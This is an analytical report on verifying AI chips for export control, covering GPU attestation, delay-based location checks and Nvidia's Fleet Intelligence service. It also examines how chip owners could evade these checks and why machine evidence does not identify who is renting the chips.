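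The tenant of a confidential virtual machine needs to check both the CPU and the GPU. Intel's Trust Authority service checks the CPU's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, and places Nvidia's token inside its own. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's issues no token at all. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026), still a draft in May 2026, proposes a common format for such combined results in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

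### Servers, racks and other makers' chips

Large training runs need many GPUs working together, so a scheme that could attest only isolated chips would miss much of what a regulator cares about. Nvidia first addressed this with Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s. It includes the GPUs and the four NVSwitches between them in one confidential virtual machine. According to Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the verifier checks that all the GPUs are in this mode, that the switches are configured properly and that the connections match the expected layout.

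If the Johor servers follow this design, the regulator would receive evidence on 128 groups, totalling 1,024 GPUs and 512 switches. This would show which chips share a server but not how the servers connect to one another, so it couldn't settle whether two sites count as "linked data centers" under the November rule. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also describes attestation for some of the company's network adapters and newer switches. That could help establish which network equipment is genuine, but the regulator would still need a reliable map of the connections.

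The Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, uses the same procedure for a single GPU and produces the same fields, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. One field in the list of claims is still described as checking only whether the chip is an Ampere or a Hopper, presumably because Nvidia hasn't updated the description. Nvidia's release notes in August 2025 listed only single-GPU confidential computing for the B200, but the company now says the B200 and B300 support it across up to eight GPUs.

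For the Vera Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain covering a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The table compares the three generations in confidential mode.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs | CPU | Performance, according to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV | CPU–GPU transfers limited to about 4 GB per second (H100, 2023) |
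| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV | 1.0 to 7.5 per cent lower throughput when running one language model (B300) |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Within the protected domain | Nvidia Vera | "Near-unencrypted performance" |

A cloud service may support fewer modes than its chips do. Google Cloud's Confidential Space, for example, supports only the single-GPU mode, so a customer couldn't use its confidential mode to train on eight GPUs together.

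Nvidia's certificates and reference values cover only its own products. To include AMD's Instinct accelerators, a regulator's verifier would need a certificate authority and reference values for those chips. The regulator would also have to decide whether AMD's protections were strong enough to treat a valid AMD result as equivalent to one from Nvidia. Birkholz and colleagues leave such judgements to the verifier's policy.

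When a neocloud rents out H100s, Nvidia certifies the chips and the neocloud reports on their use. Google and Amazon, however, design and own the TPU and Trainium chips that they rent to customers. If Google certified its own TPUs, the regulator would be relying on the company under inspection to vouch for the evidence, and might want an outside laboratory to examine the chips and the process for issuing keys.

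### The performance cost

Nertney reports that an H100 in confidential mode computes and reads its own memory at full speed, because it decrypts data on arrival. Transfers between the GPU and the CPU are slower. Each processor leaves encrypted data for the other in an area of shared memory called a bounce buffer, and in 2023 the CPU's encryption speed limited these transfers to about 4 GB per second. At that rate, filling an H100's 80 GB of memory would take about 20 seconds. That delay hardly matters if the chip then works on the same data for hours, but the transfer limit would badly slow a job that keeps moving data back and forth.

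Newer systems may avoid much of this delay. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a direct encrypted connection that needs no bounce buffer, but the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must support it.

Nvidia's later tests used a server with B300s running Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters. The company compared throughput with confidential computing on and off, using two input lengths and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. The slowdown ranged from 1.0 to 7.5 per cent and averaged 3.9 per cent across the 14 combinations. Only two of the 14 results reached the "98% of performance" that Nvidia advertises. If the worst result applied to the Johor rental, the tenant would lose throughput equivalent to about 77 of its 1,024 chips.

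That comparison is rough because the Johor chips are older and the tenant might be training a model instead of running a finished one. Nvidia also ran these tests itself, on a single model and with software changes meant to reduce the slowdown.

Most of this slowdown comes from encryption rather than attestation. Nvidia says attestation at startup adds no delay to individual requests once the workload is running. A regulator that wanted only the identity and firmware of each chip could probably use attestation outside confidential mode and spare tenants the slowdown. It would then be harder to object to attestation on performance grounds.

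### Protecting a tenant and checking an owner

The threat model is a bigger obstacle than speed. Nertney's white paper mainly covers the case of a tenant who doesn't trust the data centre operator. Confidential mode should stop the operator's software from reading or altering the tenant's code and data, and defeat basic physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic between the CPU and GPU. The tenant has a strong reason to check the attestation carefully because its own secrets are at risk.

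In compute reporting, the regulator is the party that needs protection, because the operator and tenant may both want to deceive it. If the Singapore company in Johor has a hidden parent in Shenzhen, it gains nothing by exposing a false report from the data centre. The regulator can't rely on the tenant to report deception, so it has to check the attestations itself.

Some of the tenant's protections also make reporting harder. Full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what the tenant is doing. It also restricts the server's management processor to basic information about the card's health. Both measures are sensible for privacy, but they remove readings that an operator could use to estimate how hard the chips are working.

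Nertney also excludes denial of service from the threats that the H100 is designed to resist. An operator can always disconnect a GPU's power or network. A tenant would have an outage, but its data would still be protected. If the chip stopped responding to a regulator, the regulator wouldn't know whether it was broken, under maintenance or being shipped to another country. Any reporting scheme would need to specify how long a chip can go without responding before someone investigates.

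Physical access gives the owner a much greater advantage, since it may keep the chips for years in a building it controls. Birkholz and colleagues note that possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so an organisation may trust machines on its own premises but not those belonging to others. A regulator would have less reason to trust the chips it wants to check, because they belong to someone else. O'Gara and colleagues argue that governance hardware must withstand physical attacks by well-resourced actors, potentially including states.

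Researchers with physical access to machines have undermined some of the guarantees of confidential computing. Nvidia never promised complete protection, and Nertney's 2023 white paper lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. This is reasonable for a cloud product, because a tenant worried about such attacks can choose a provider with locked buildings and vetted staff, but a regulator can't choose who owns the chips. If an owner obtained a device key, signatures made with it would no longer prove that the chip was present or even switched on. Nvidia could revoke the certificate only after learning that the owner had the key.

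How much this matters depends on the owner. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes between commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. He argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification methods do for nuclear material, but doesn't have to make it impossible. This standard seems realistic for a commercial data centre in Johor, which would risk losing its supply of new chips if it were caught. A state that already had all the chips it expected to get would have less to lose from detection.

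Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone looks for it, so remote attestation would still need some physical inspections. In the IETF architecture described by Birkholz and colleagues, a verifier can store the keys of specific devices and trust only those, instead of every device that a manufacturer has certified. An inspector in Johor could therefore record the certificates of all 1,024 chips during a visit, and the regulator would then accept replies only from those chips. On later visits, the inspector could open a random sample of servers and check the chips for damage.

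## How response delay shows where a chip is

A chip's signed answer takes longer to arrive from farther away, so a landmark server can use the delay to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. The signature alone doesn't show where the chip is.

### The distance limit

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends one of the Johor chips a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock when the answer arrives. Nobody can predict the nonce, so nobody can send the signed answer early. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock, because the landmark records both times.

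Call the measured time t, the distance to the chip d and the highest possible signal speed v. The challenge and the answer together travel at least 2d, which takes at least 2d/v. The measured time can't be shorter than that, so:

d ≤ vt/2

No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip's answer reaches the Singapore landmark within 2 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 300 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The nearest part of China, leaving aside disputed islands in the South China Sea, is the southern coast of Hainan, roughly 1,900 km away. A chip there would need at least 12.7 milliseconds to answer, however good its connection.

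Light in optical fibre is slower and covers only about 200 km per millisecond. The table gives the distance limit at both speeds.

| Time until the answer arrives | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum | Limit at fibre speed | Where the chip could be, using the vacuum limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ms | 30 km | 20 km | Singapore or just across the water |
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia |
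| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Much of South-East Asia, but not Hainan or mainland China |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Southern China is possible |

The regulator could rule out Hainan and the mainland by accepting only answers that arrive within 12 milliseconds. Showing that the chips are in Johor and not in Singapore would be much harder, because the two are so close that a fraction of a millisecond matters. The response delay would therefore only partly support the data centre's claim about its location.

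Brass and Aarne (2024) make a similar distinction in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They see several unsolved problems in locating a chip that could be anywhere in the world. Checking that a chip is outside a restricted country is simpler, and they think chip makers should probably add that feature as soon as possible.

### Several landmarks

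One timed answer puts the chip somewhere inside a circle around the landmark. A second landmark adds another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, gets an answer from the same chip in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 km of Kuala Lumpur. This rules out the south-eastern part of the Singapore circle, but the chip could still be in Johor, Singapore or the Indonesian island of Batam.

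A landmark close to the chips would help more, since an answer within 0.1 milliseconds would show that they are no more than 15 km away. But the chips' owner could also reach it more easily. Brass and Aarne warn that someone who took over a landmark could make it report false times, and they cite research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

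Some owners may not want to reveal even a rough location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding secure governance hardware to AI chips, would let the device contact the landmark and time the response itself. The device could then report only that it is inside a permitted area. This would protect privacy better, but the regulator would have to trust the device's clock and software as well as its key.

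### Delays on real networks

The formula holds however slowly the response travels, but a slower response gives a looser limit on how far away the chip could be. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. Brass and Aarne describe a packet from Moscow to New York that might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. They also give an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

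Congestion and detours can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a landmark can repeat the challenge and keep the fastest answer. An unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 attempts. The plan would also have the landmarks measure the delays between one another. The distances between landmarks are known, so these measurements show how far a signal normally travels in a given time. The landmarks can then use that rate to convert a chip's delay into an estimated distance.

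Calibration narrows the area a good deal. The unsigned plan cites Kohls and Diaz, who located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues, who needed 450 landmarks for similar precision in the United States. But unlike a physical limit, a calibrated estimate assumes that the chip's owner has an ordinary internet connection, and an owner who wants to cheat may pay for a better one.

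The choice between fibre speed and vacuum speed can change the result. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka, one way. At fibre speed, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, so they conclude that it is implausible that the chip is in China. At vacuum speed, the limit would be about 1,400 km, enough to include Shanghai. If someone resold the chip and installed it in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 milliseconds. The fibre-speed limit would be 4,848 km, and the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

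It is safer to assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, because no signal can go faster. But Brass and Aarne tried this assumption with real network timings and think chips in permitted places might fail the test more than half the time. The problem should be smaller in Johor, where a chip near Singapore has more than 10 milliseconds to spare. A chip in Seoul, about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, would have to answer a local landmark within 4 milliseconds to show that it isn't in Qingdao.

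The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign the nonce. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum possible distance, calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum, so if a chip in Johor took 13 milliseconds to sign, the check could never rule out Hainan. The landmark could subtract the normal signing time, but an owner who made the chip sign faster could then use the time saved to hide extra distance.

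Most accelerators can't connect to a landmark directly, so the server's CPU would handle the connection. If the CPU answered the timed messages itself, the result would locate the CPU, and the accelerator could be somewhere else. Under the unsigned plan, the CPU should only relay messages the accelerator has signed. This makes signing speed important, but the plan gives no figure for it.

### Landmark numbers and cost

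Brass and Aarne expect that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to check worldwide that chips are outside restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe are far from China and Russia, so a few landmarks each would do. East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe would need more, perhaps one for each major city. Locating chips more precisely would take a larger network. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 landmarks, and notes that operators could rent existing cloud servers.

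Brass and Aarne tentatively estimate that each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 40 landmarks would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, which fits their estimate that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Avellar and Grunewald give much higher figures in their September 2026 paper: under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They attribute these figures to Brass and Aarne, though Brass and Aarne's 2024 report gives the lower figures. At the top of the range, one year of landmarks would cost slightly more than the $12 million that the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to spend on the Chip Security Act over six years. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers set up the network, and they consider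 the cost low compared with the major manufacturers' profits.

They rate the method as highly effective and say companies or BIS could put it in place in about a year. The manufacturer would first issue a firmware and software update and set up landmarks near the main data-centre hubs. BIS would then periodically ask exporters or chip owners to start a check with the nearest landmark. Owners would also have to let the messages through their firewalls, so the method depends on their cooperation.

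Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has built a "rudimentary version" for the H100. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, also mentions working H100 prototypes. Neither source describes the design or gives test results. CAIS Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), but doesn't say whether anyone has achieved this with an H100. These reports suggest that the H100 can take part in such an exchange, but they don't show how often a chip whose location was reported honestly would fail the test in a busy data centre.

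### How an owner could cheat

An owner can easily slow the answers down, for instance by sending them over a longer route. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study in which added delay moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Such delays could cause errors in a system that estimates a chip's location. They wouldn't help an owner who has to show that a chip is outside China, because a slow answer can't show that. The owner could still blame the network, so the regulator would need a rule about how many slow answers justify an investigation. The unsigned plan would compare results over hours or days before flagging a chip.

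Speeding up the answers is harder but more useful to a smuggler. A company can lease dark fibre (unused optical cable) to send its traffic by a more direct route with no congestion. Brass and Aarne estimate that this costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which a large smuggling operation could afford. But if the Johor chips were really in Hainan, even a perfectly straight cable to Singapore would give a round trip of about 19 milliseconds. That would fool the regulator only if it had based its limits on slower, ordinary connections.

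A stolen key would defeat the check, because the delay shows the location of whatever holds the key. If the operator copied the keys from all 1,024 chips to an ordinary server in Johor, that server could answer the Singapore landmark within 2 milliseconds while the chips ran in Shenzhen. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protecting the key the main security issue for this kind of location check.

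James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, though a motivated attacker might obtain them. The operator in Johor would have to repeat the extraction for every chip.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware fingerprint, the measurable differences between it and other chips, so that identification does not depend on a key. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. A regulator would want to see it work on thousands of chips of the same model before relying on it.

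### IP addresses, GPS and inspections

The simplest way to locate a machine is to look up its internet (IP) address in a table of known locations, but a proxy server or anonymising service can hide the real address (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015). A Shenzhen operator could send its traffic through a server in Johor and appear to be in Malaysia. Measuring the response delay from a landmark would reveal the extra travel time, whereas looking up the address wouldn't.

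GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions, but Brass and Aarne cite an attack in which researchers faked the signal with about $200 of equipment. The signal also often fails to get through data centre walls. The unsigned plan includes a suggestion to use signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, which receivers can authenticate, as an extra check for buildings near a restricted border. The owner would have to install antennas for this.

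Network delays and stolen keys don't affect an inspector who visits the building. Avellar and Grunewald also rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but they consider them invasive and too laborious and costly for routine checks. Inspectors can also be deceived, as the Super Micro case suggests. The defendants allegedly staged non-working replicas, which couldn't have signed a nonce and so would have failed a delay-based check. However, an inspector can look for damage to a genuine chip, which a landmark can't do. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods. Landmarks would monitor for problems continuously, video inspections would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit when something looked wrong or the export was especially risky.

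They also describe a cheaper physical check, in which BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a place such as a US embassy. The extra work should be modest, since data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs). If a tenth of the Johor chips were missing, a request for 20 chips would include at least one missing chip about 88 per cent of the time. Embassy staff would still have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

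### Chips in transit or storage

A chip can answer a landmark only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore can't detect a diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This gap is serious because a smuggler may never install the chips at the declared address. If the 1,024 H100s went from the factory to a warehouse in Singapore and then to Shenzhen, the landmarks would not detect the journey.

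The regulator could still notice that the chips had never answered, if it had a list of exported chips and a deadline for the first check. But if the deadline were 90 days after export, a smuggler could have nearly three months before anyone began to look. A shorter deadline would flag more of the honest buyers whose buildings weren't ready.

The same problem arises when an owner switches chips off for repair, storage or resale. The unsigned plan would require owners to report this, but the reports would be the owners' own statements. An inspector could confirm that stored chips were still in the warehouse, or the regulator could ask for a random sample of them.

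Timing checks also cannot reach some working data centres because they have no outside network connection. Industry groups have objected to the Chip Security Act for this reason. CAIS Action Fund replies that the owners of such sites could use the bill's other options, but the regulator would then get no timing evidence from those chips.

### The dispute over feasibility

Technology and semiconductor trade associations want years of further review, and proof that location verification works "at a global deployment scale", before the law requires it. CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the method. The associations' members sell the chips, so they could lose money if a rule made exports slower or less attractive.

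CAIS Action Fund's best evidence comes from Nvidia, which has said that such a system would be "technically feasible to develop". But according to AI Frontiers, Nvidia was referring to a system that would transmit "limited telemetry", including location and system configuration. A chip could report its location without being able to prove it to someone who distrusts its owner. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has since built optional software that uses communication delay, which makes it hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible.

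Some of the companies that call the problem solvable also have a commercial interest. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, argues for timing chips' answers. GeoComply sells location checks and could gain customers from a legal requirement. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best, a security director at Rambus, which sells chip security technology, says the difficulty of trusting pings is "solvable with authenticated network connectivity". Best is probably right that authentication can stop an impostor who lacks the key from answering, but it wouldn't shorten a slow network route or protect a key from someone who has the chip in a laboratory.

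The associations have a stronger case on reliability than on basic feasibility. Even without a worldwide deployment, a trial in a few data centres could measure how quickly an H100 signs a nonce and how often a chip in Johor fails to answer a Singapore landmark in time. The trial would need the owners' consent and inspectors to confirm where the chips are.

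## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the system now in use

Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that gathers chip identities, firmware checks and locations from customers' data centres. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Nvidia built it mainly to help operators look after their machines, which affects how far a regulator can rely on it.

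### From the server to Nvidia's cloud

An operator creates an account on Nvidia's cloud platform, fills in a survey and waits for Nvidia to approve its application, according to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*. It then installs a small program, the agent, on each server and enrols it with a token from its account. The server appears in the operator's inventory within about five minutes.

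As NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows, readings go from the GPU through the driver and Nvidia's management software to the agent, which assesses the machine's health and can send the results to Nvidia's servers. The readings cover utilisation, memory, power, temperature, errors and the links between GPUs, along with the server's CPU, disks and network. The agent can't change any settings on the machine. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects.

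Open code is less reassuring for a regulator, because an operator that controls the server could alter the agent and send invented readings. The operator couldn't forge an attestation, because the chip signs it. Fleet Intelligence collects attestations daily or on demand and sends them to the Nvidia verification service described earlier, which returns a pass or a fail. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, enrolment also gives the agent an address for nonces, which suggests that Nvidia, not the operator, chooses these random numbers.

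The agent works with Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, but Nvidia offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The Johor H100s are Hopper chips, so they would appear in the inventory without attestation. The H100 itself can sign attestations, and Nvidia's separate software can check them, but a regulator would have to ask for that check as well.

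### Measured and entered locations

In December 2025, TechInformed relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip was in. The software would partly use the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers, much as other internet location services do. Such a measurement would be weaker than a landmark check unless the chip signed the timed answers.

According to Nvidia's instructions for the released service, the operator enters the location information. Each server belongs to a compute zone, which represents a region or a data centre, and the operator names the zone when it enrols the server. According to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*, the operator can then edit the zone's GPS coordinates. The operator can also add free-form tags to servers, including one for their physical location. If the Johor operator moved 40 of its servers to another country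 without changing the zone name, the zone's coordinates would still point to Johor.

The inventory report also gives each server's city, country, latitude and longitude. These might come from the zone, the server's internet address or a timed exchange, which a regulator should trust to different degrees. TecnoAndroid (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't specified how it will verify locations during audits. Version 1.5 of the service added network latency measurements, but the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* present them as a troubleshooting aid.

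Until Nvidia explains its method, a regulator would be wise to treat the reported location as the operator's own statement.

### From optional to mandatory

Nvidia first publicly described Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". It added that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The subject was sensitive because China's main cybersecurity regulator had summoned the company over its chips' verification functions, as Tom's Hardware reported at the time. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that, because the service was voluntary, a smuggler could decline to take part.

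The service became generally available in May 2026, free for chip owners, operators and cloud tenants. Early customers included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

In November, Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian companies to enrol before they could become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia hadn't said whether existing partners would need to enrol.

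The wider requirement followed on 30 November, the day before chief executive Jensen Huang was due to meet three House committees behind closed doors. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that neoclouds outside the US will have to provide additional information about where their products are, for use in US government audits. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and would apply the November remote-access rule worldwide. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the start date and the chip generations covered are still unknown.

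Nvidia set the requirement itself and could presumably relax it, but the Chip Security Act might give it legal weight. Eastland describes the bill as requiring a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Fleet Intelligence clearly monitors inventory, so Commerce might accept it even if operators enter the locations themselves.

### Over 100,000 GPUs

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing. That is about 98 times the number in the Johor rental, but Nvidia hasn't given a total from which to calculate the share covered. For example, 100,000 would be half of the Nvidia GPUs at neoclouds outside the US if those neoclouds had 200,000, but 5 per cent if they had two million.

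Even these percentages are based on counting all the enrolled chips as belonging to neoclouds outside the US, and some probably don't, since Lambda is an American company. For comparison, Nvidia says it operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service.

The companies that enrolled while the service was voluntary may also have had the least to hide. If inspectors found none of those 100,000 chips missing, it would be unsafe to assume the same of chips at companies that had not enrolled. The number of enrolled Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips would be more useful, because the service can verify the identity of only those chips.

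### What an auditor would receive

An organisation that enrols its servers can see their data, but other organisations can't unless its administrator invites them. NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains that this applies even to the cloud provider when its tenant has enrolled the machines. The tenant's administrator can give the provider a special role that shows slightly more hardware detail than an ordinary viewer sees.

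It is less clear what Nvidia's own staff can see. The records are stored on Nvidia's servers, and Jacobs writes that the company can see if its chips appear where they are not permitted. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Both BIS and a neocloud deciding whether to enroll would want to know which account is correct.

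Nvidia hasn't described an automatic feed to BIS. Reports of the November announcement also differ on who would verify the identity and location of chips in an audit. Infobae says customers would use the tool to check their own chips, while TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* says Nvidia would. If customers did it, the company under investigation would be handling the evidence.

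An audit would most likely use the inventory report, which lists each server's GPUs, serial numbers, firmware, zone and location. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator generates this report itself and chooses which dates, zones and tags to include. Since version 1.5, the operator can also request a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature should reveal any later editing, but it can't show whether the operator enrolled every server or used the filters to leave anything out. BIS would therefore need to specify the filters or ask Nvidia to produce the report.

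Auditors investigating a diversion from 18 months earlier might also find that the records were gone. NVIDIA's *Settings* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change.

Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to enrol. The software can't switch off a chip, so Nvidia could only apply commercial pressure, by refusing to sell the neocloud more chips or taking away its partner status. That should work fairly well on a growing business that needs next year's hardware, but much less well on a front company that planned to buy once and disappear.

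Operators can also leave after enrolling, with a single command that deletes the agent's credentials and stops the reports to Nvidia. The inventory shows when each server last checked in, so anyone monitoring it would notice that the reports had stopped.

A bare-metal tenant could run that command itself. If the Singapore company did this on all 128 Johor servers, the data centre would fail to meet its obligation to Nvidia without having touched the machines. A careful neocloud would forbid this in its rental contracts.

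### The Megaspeed dispute

The case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia hardware, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a chip count. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating the company for more than a year over suspected chip diversion, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The best-known figure in the case comes from C4ADS, a nonprofit that linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed. Purchases aren't evidence of smuggling. In the same investigation, C4ADS identified $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. That is about 0.3 per cent of the purchase figure, and Tom's Hardware doesn't attribute those shipments to Megaspeed.

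Huang has called his dealings with the firm "completely normal" and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the firm's GPUs. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses him of lying about what he knew of chip diversion. Neither statement shows where the chips are. Nvidia's count is more specific than Warren's accusation, but Nvidia sold the chips and has an interest in finding that none are missing.

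To check the count, an outsider would need its date, the sites, the serial numbers and the number of chips Megaspeed had bought. The date matters because a Malaysian data centre ended Megaspeed's contract in April 2026 and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. If Megaspeed had chips in that building, they would have had to move or change hands, and any earlier count would be out of date.

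Fleet Intelligence could supply dated lists of serial numbers, although these can contain errors too. Nvidia had to fix a fault that gave some GB200 GPUs duplicate serial numbers in the inventory. The service also can't attest the A100s and H100s among the GPUs C4ADS traced. Even a complete count wouldn't show who had rented the chips remotely.

### The Johor rental in Fleet Intelligence

If the Johor operator enrolled all 128 servers, the regulator would get some information on each claim in the monthly report.

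| Claim | What Fleet Intelligence could provide | What the regulator would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are genuine and in a known state | Chip identifiers, serial numbers and firmware versions | Attestation, because the chips are H100s |
| The chips are in Johor | A city, a country and coordinates | A stated method of measuring them |
| The data centre has allocated the chips to this customer | An identifier for the enrolled account | The tenant's verified identity and the rental period |
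| The reported usage is true | Utilisation and power readings over time | A computation record that the operator can't alter |

Replacing the H100s with Blackwell chips would largely fix the gap in the first row. The usage readings are also useful, because high utilisation and power would contradict a report from the data centre that the chips had been idle all month. But utilisation isn't a FLOP count, and an operator that had tampered with the agent could make the readings match its report.

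Newer chips would not fill the gap in customer information, because none of the fields that Nvidia describes gives a tenant's verified identity. The service's customer identifier, ncaId, refers to whoever enrolled the servers. If the data centre enrolled them, the Singapore company might not appear anywhere in the record.

If the Singapore company enrolled the servers itself, the identifier would refer to its Nvidia account, which would be closer to what the regulator needs. However, Nvidia's sign-up instructions mention only an email address, a survey and an application, not company documents or proof of ownership, so a parent company in Shenzhen could stay hidden.

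The operator could also add the tenant's name as a tag. But tags are free-form text that the operator can add or remove at any time, so a tag would be no more reliable than the data centre's own spreadsheet.

Nvidia may soon need better customer records for its own purposes. Tom's Hardware says the company has reportedly told cloud providers to provide at least 51 per cent of their computing services to customers outside China. Fleet Intelligence could help Nvidia count the chips at each provider, but Nvidia would have to ask the provider who was renting them.

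## Why proof about a machine does not identify its user

Another company could take over the Johor rental without anyone touching a chip. All 1,024 H100s would still sign valid attestations and respond to the Singapore landmark on time, because neither check involves the customer. To find out who is using the chips, a regulator has to follow the records from the hardware to the account, the company and its owners. Most of those records come from the data centre or the customer itself.

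### From the chip to its users

The table starts with the chip and adds one layer at a time. The last column gives a change that could leave the evidence for the layer below intact.

| Layer | Evidence | Who vouches for it | What can change unnoticed from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Signed attestation | Nvidia | (Lowest layer) |
| Server | Inventory list, or a joint attestation in the eight-GPU confidential mode | Data centre, or Nvidia for the joint attestation | Someone moves the chips to another server |
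| Virtual machine | Hypervisor records, or a CPU attestation in confidential mode | Whoever runs the hypervisor, or the CPU maker | One customer's virtual machine replaces another's |
| Job scheduler | Log of jobs, usernames and servers | Whoever runs the scheduler | Another user's job starts on the same machines |
| Account | Contract, bills and login records | Data centre | Someone else uses the same login |
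| Legal entity | Certificate of incorporation and registry extract | Company registry | Another company takes over the account and keeps the login |
| Beneficial owner | Ownership chart and shareholder register | Mostly the company itself | The shares change hands but the company's name and number don't |
| Customers of a reseller | Sublease contracts | The tenant | The tenant rents capacity to someone new |

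In the Johor servers' normal mode, a chip's signature doesn't show which server the chip is in, so the regulator would depend on the data centre's inventory. If a technician moved eight GPUs during a repair and forgot to update the inventory, the GPUs could be listed under the wrong customer but would still pass attestation.

Where customers share servers, a provider could stop one customer's virtual machine at noon and start another's on the same chips five minutes later. A CPU attestation would describe the software in the new virtual machine. But if both customers had started from the same standard software image, the measurements could be identical for both.

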